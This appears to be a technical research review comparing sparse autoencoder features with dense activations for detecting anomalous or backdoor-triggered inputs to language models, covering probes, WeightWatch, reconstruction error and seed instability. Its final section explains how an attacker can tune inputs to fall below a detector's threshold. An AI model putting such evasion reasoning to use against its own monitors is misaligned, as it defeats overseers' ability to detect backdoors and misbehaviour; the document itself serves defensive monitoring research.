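An AUROC that rounds to 100.0% is at least 99.95%. This guarantees recall of at least 99% at a 5% FPR, 95% at 1%, and 50% at 0.1%, but guarantees no recall at 0.05%. On modular addition, the count of new features has an AUROC of 98.6%, which guarantees recall of at least 72% at a 5% FPR but none at 1%. These minimums apply when the threshold is set on the normal test prompts, not the trusted ones.

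### Why the detectors failed on Llama

The detectors did much better on some of the same tasks with Mistral. On city populations, the dense Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 100% with Mistral in EleutherAI's earlier update, compared with 49.1% with Llama. Averaged over all tasks, Mistral's AUROC was 87.1% in the update and 81.6% in the paper. The paper's figure matches the average of its results for layer 25 alone on eight tasks, whereas the update combined layers.

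To explain the difference between the models, the team measured how far apart the two kinds of prompt lie in the dense activations:

*S* = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance)

No detector did well when the separation *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had lower separation than Mistral. An SAE would have little signal to use when *S* is low, because its pre-activations are linear functions of the same dense activations.

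EleutherAI found this discouraging because the name did affect Llama's behaviour on city populations and sentiment, yet the detectors barely registered the difference. Detection also worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would not. The detectors therefore seem to respond to the character in the prompt, or to the model's way of answering, rather than specifically to wrong answers.

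Changing what the detector measured sometimes affected detection far more than switching from dense activations to SAE features. The team also estimated how much the model's answer would change if they replaced the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. On inference between sentences, the local outlier factor in Mistral had an AUROC of 95.7% with these estimated effects and 51.3% with activations. But the effects did not consistently beat activations over all tasks, and simply combining the two did not help.

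### OpenAI's comparison with labelled examples

Tillman and Mossing studied ChatGPT-4o at OpenAI. They trained probes (linear classifiers) to recognise harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive or negative film reviews. Their SAE had 512,000 features and used TopK with *k* = 64 during training.

For the probes, they replaced TopK with a single JumpReLU threshold for all features, set so that 64 features were active per token on average. Each feature's output then depended only on its own pre-activation. The same replacement would let a detector use the number of active features in an existing TopK SAE as a signal, since that number could then vary from token to token.

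With enough labelled examples, a probe trained on the sparse features' maximum values over the tokens generally did better than one trained on the last token's dense activations. Taking the maximum of each dense activation over the tokens gave little or no benefit. This is consistent with the linearity argument, because a maximum over tokens is nonlinear and depends on which directions the detector measures. A concept that appears strongly at one token can set the matching feature's maximum, whereas a dense activation's maximum may come from something unrelated.

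Tillman and Mossing tested how well SAE probes transfer by training on English and testing on other languages, and by making a similar split between conversations and other passages. In two of four cases, the SAE probes did worse on unfamiliar data than dense probes that performed equally well on familiar data. Adding a question about the category to the prompt and probing the dense activations after it required fewer labelled examples and transferred better, but needed extra computation for each passage.

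Probes on pre-activations and probes on thresholded values performed about equally well when both used the maximum over tokens. This is the closest published evidence on whether thresholding matters, but taking the maximum makes the two versions nearly the same. A feature that exceeds the cutoff on any token has the same maximum before and after JumpReLU. The versions differ only for features that stay below the cutoff throughout the passage, so the test provides little evidence about small changes spread over many inactive features.

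### Why a labelled probe is an easier problem

A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which features matter, but a detector fitted on normal data alone has to monitor all of them. Suppose an OOD input raises one of 16,384 independent Gaussian features by 3 standard deviations. At a 1% FPR, a probe that uses only this feature has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations and catches 75% of such inputs. A detector that uses the maximum over all features has a threshold of 4.85 and catches about 4%.

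The probe's high recall shows that the feature contains the evidence, but not that an operator could have found it without examples. Tillman and Mossing reached competitive results for harassment with only ten features, which they chose using labels. The probe also has a narrower purpose, since one trained on harassment would not be expected to flag an unfamiliar language or a corrupted file.

Their test sets are also too small to measure the low FPRs that rare inputs require. The harassment test had 373 negative passages, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of almost 0.3%.

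### Answerability and transfer between datasets

Heindrich and colleagues tested whether SAE features keep their meaning when the data change. They looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable from the model's input or training. For example, a question might ask where a singer was born when the accompanying passage about her does not say.

Features were selected using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, and a simple classifier was fitted to each feature. On new SQuAD questions, the best single features were about 80% accurate at layer 31, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on all dense activations. The dense probe should do better on familiar data, because it can reproduce any single feature's pre-activation or use a better combination of the dense activations.

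On other datasets, the results were uneven for both:

- On equations that might contain an unknown variable, several features and the dense probe did well.
- On a second set of passages with questions, a few features matched the dense probe.
- On yes-or-no questions, the features did badly.
- On questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, some features did well and the dense probe did badly.

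When the team searched on each dataset, it found at least one feature with over 80% accuracy on that dataset. But when it searched on SQuAD, it often selected other features. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not generally improve it on the other datasets.

The main results use pre-activations because the team found more relevant features with them. Many features were inactive after JumpReLU, so a search on thresholded values missed them, although the overall pattern of transfer was the same. This modestly favours pre-activations, but the team measured accuracy with labelled data, not recall at a fixed FPR.

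A detector that keeps only features chosen on known anomalies could fail in the same way on a new kind of anomaly. Keeping every feature avoids this risk but adds noise, which requires a higher threshold.

### The missing-feature objection

An SAE learns its features from its training data, so it probably has no feature for an anomaly that never appeared there. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, make this objection about backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model abandon its safety rules. They argue that an SAE cannot learn a feature for a backdoor unless a sizeable share of its training activations comes from inputs containing the trigger.

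The objection is strongest against detectors that wait for a specific feature to fire. Pre-activations still change when no feature matches the anomaly, but the change is spread thinly. Suppose 768 dense activations are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 on normal data, and an anomaly shifts them by 6 along one direction. The SAE has 16,384 features. At a 1% FPR, recall is approximately:

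| Detector | Recall |
|---|---|
| Maximum pre-activation, one feature points in the anomaly's direction | 88% |
| Maximum pre-activation, all features point in random directions | 2% |
| Mahalanobis distance on dense activations | 8% |

If no feature matches the anomaly, even the best-aligned feature typically shifts by less than one standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the dictionary, but it includes the noise of all 768 dimensions, which makes the shift harder to detect. An SAE could therefore do much better than dense activations on anomalies that match its features and worse on those that do not.

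However, not every anomaly is entirely new to the SAE. Cooking questions may be OOD for a bank's assistant even though an SAE trained on general text has features for food. The objection matters most when the operator trains the SAE only on the normal data, or when the anomaly is also new to the model.

### Training on mixed data

One approach is to train the SAE on all available data, including unlabelled data that may contain anomalies, so that it can form features for anomalies nobody has labelled. The next step is to use trusted normal data to learn how each feature usually behaves.

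EleutherAI's results with dense activations give this idea some support. A score called quantum entropy compares the trusted data with the whole unlabelled test set and gives extra weight to directions in which the test set varies unusually. Its average AUROC was 93.6% on Mistral and 79.1% on Llama, higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance on both. But anomalies were not rare in those test sets, so they had a large effect on the directions of greatest variation.

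Principal component analysis can fail to separate anomalies from normal inputs when the anomalies are rare. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the activations of a backdoored model on 626 prompts without the trigger. When they added 313 prompts with the trigger, the first two components separated the two groups, but they did not when only ten were added, or 1.6% of the total. An SAE might still learn a feature from so few examples because it has thousands of directions available, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not test one.

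Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark in which Wu and colleagues tested how well several methods detect concepts in text. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, the SAE method's F1 score fell from 70.2% to 23.9%, and the score for principal component analysis fell from 69.5% to 3.8%.

This drop seems to support the missing-feature objection, but the rarity was in the test, not in the SAE's training data. F1 falls when positives become rare even if the detector stays the same, because false alarms then outnumber correct ones. If *r* is recall, α the FPR and *R* the number of negatives per positive,

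F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *R*α).

Treating each method as one detector with fixed recall and FPR, we can solve for both from its two F1 scores:

| Method | F1 at 50% positives | F1 at 1% positives | Implied recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 70.2% | 23.9% | 56% | 3.1% |
| Principal component analysis | 69.5% | 3.8% | 73% | 37% |

These are illustrations, since the published scores average over many concepts and the thresholds may have changed between tests. They show that the SAE's features may not have got worse. They also show that the balanced test was misleading, because flagging every input would have given an F1 of 67% on it.

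### Finding directions in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's own detector, WeightWatch, finds its directions without examples of the anomaly. It subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model and takes the directions in which the difference affects the output most. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the dense activations on ordinary conversations, then flags any input with a token whose similarity falls outside that range.

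In eight of nine backdoor setups, WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, with an FPR below 1%. In the ninth, where the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", it flagged 67%. The team suspects that these words were common in the calibration conversations and had widened the normal ranges. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

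The limits on range checks also apply to WeightWatch. Its false-positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*, where *t* is the number of directions and *n* is the number of normal inputs. With 40 directions in each of 32 layers, *t* is 1,280, so about 256,000 normal inputs are needed to bring the bound down to 1%.

These results show that well-chosen directions can give high recall at a low FPR without an SAE. They do not show that dense activations are better than SAE features in general, because the backdoor tests did not include an SAE detector, and WeightWatch needs the original model's weights and targets only behaviour that fine-tuning introduced.

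### Looking for unusual combinations

Another reply is that an anomaly may combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of normal inputs but almost never together. An input that activates both is unusual, although neither feature is unusual by itself.

If the detector uses only correlations, pre-activations offer no advantage over dense activations, which already determine those correlations. But whether two features are active together depends nonlinearly on the dense activations, so thresholded features could provide information that a covariance matrix doesn't contain.

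A detector cannot flag every pair of features that is missing from the calibration data, because many pairs will be missing by chance. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million possible pairs, and a token with 64 active features contains 2,016 of them.

EleutherAI's two SAE scores did not test whether combinations of features help detection, because one treats the features as independent and the other counts them separately. Shaheen and Mendelson's gain from using pairs of features in adjacent layers is encouraging, but it may only reflect how rare the pairs are.

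### Reconstruction error as a score

A third reply is to measure the SAE's error in reconstructing the dense activations, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², which should be high if the SAE has no feature for an anomaly.

How well the squared error detects anomalies depends on how much it varies on normal inputs. Suppose it averages 150 on normal inputs and an anomaly adds 36. If the standard deviation is 8, the anomaly is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean and easy to detect. If the standard deviation is 40, the anomaly is only 0.9 standard deviations above the mean and hard to detect. Massive activations could cause the larger spread, because a few tokens with very long activation vectors can dominate the error.

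The only direct test of reconstruction error covered here, for SAEgis, found nearly the same error on clean and attacked images. This is evidence against relying on the error alone, though perhaps not for every kind of anomaly. The attacks are meant to make a model detect familiar content that is not there, so they may produce activations that the SAE can reconstruct easily. The energy score for misspelled text includes reconstruction error, but the results do not separate its effect from that of the rest of the score.

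Even if a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error detected out-of-distribution inputs well, that would not show that sparse features are useful for detection. An autoencoder without sparsity also has reconstruction error, and ViM already uses the part of the dense activations outside their main directions. A fair test would compare the sparse autoencoder, the non-sparse autoencoder and ViM at the same FPR.

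### SAEs trained with different seeds

SAE training starts from random directions, so a different random seed can produce a different dictionary from the same data. In the models with massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, most of the top features did not recur in a second training run unless the team first removed the dominant direction. Massive activations therefore caused part of the instability.

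An operator who retrains the SAE must therefore recalculate every feature's statistics, every class profile and the final threshold. Recalibration restores the average FPR, but recall may change because the new dictionary can lack a feature that the old one had. To reproduce the detector exactly, others need the trained SAE as well as the formula.

The Mahalanobis distance on all pre-activations avoids seed instability only because it equals the distance on dense activations. Seed instability therefore affects the detectors that treat features individually, which are the only ones that could gain something from the SAE.

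Using several SAEs can make a detector less dependent on whether a single training run learns the right feature. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of learning the feature needed for the 6-standard-deviation anomaly, independently of the others. With one SAE of 16,384 features, recall averages about 36% over possible runs. With five SAEs, the chance that at least one has the feature is 92%. The threshold for the maximum rises from 4.85 to 5.16 because there are five times as many features, but average recall still increases to about 74%. Using five SAEs requires five times as much training and computation.

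A comparison with dense activations should report results for several SAEs. If recall varies by ten percentage points between seeds, a three-point advantage for one SAE is weak evidence that sparse features detect more.

### Inputs chosen to avoid the detector

All these recall figures come from fixed sets of inputs, so they don't measure how well a detector catches inputs designed to evade it. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* tested a dense Mahalanobis detector on images altered to fool a classifier. The AUROC was around 80% for a standard classifier but no better than chance for one trained to resist such images. The update acknowledges that EleutherAI did not test whether an attacker could also fool the detector.

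An attacker who has a copy of the model and the detector can adjust an input until its score falls below the detection threshold. Pre-activations give no special protection, because they change smoothly with the dense activations, so the attacker can work out which adjustments lower the score. Thresholding the pre-activations makes this search less direct, but the attacker can still try many versions of an input.

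Even random attempts can get past a detector. If the detector catches 99% of harmful inputs and each new version has an independent 1% chance of escaping, an attacker who tries 100 versions has a 63% chance of finding at least one that escapes. If the attacker tested them on a private copy of the detector, the failed attempts would not alert the operator.
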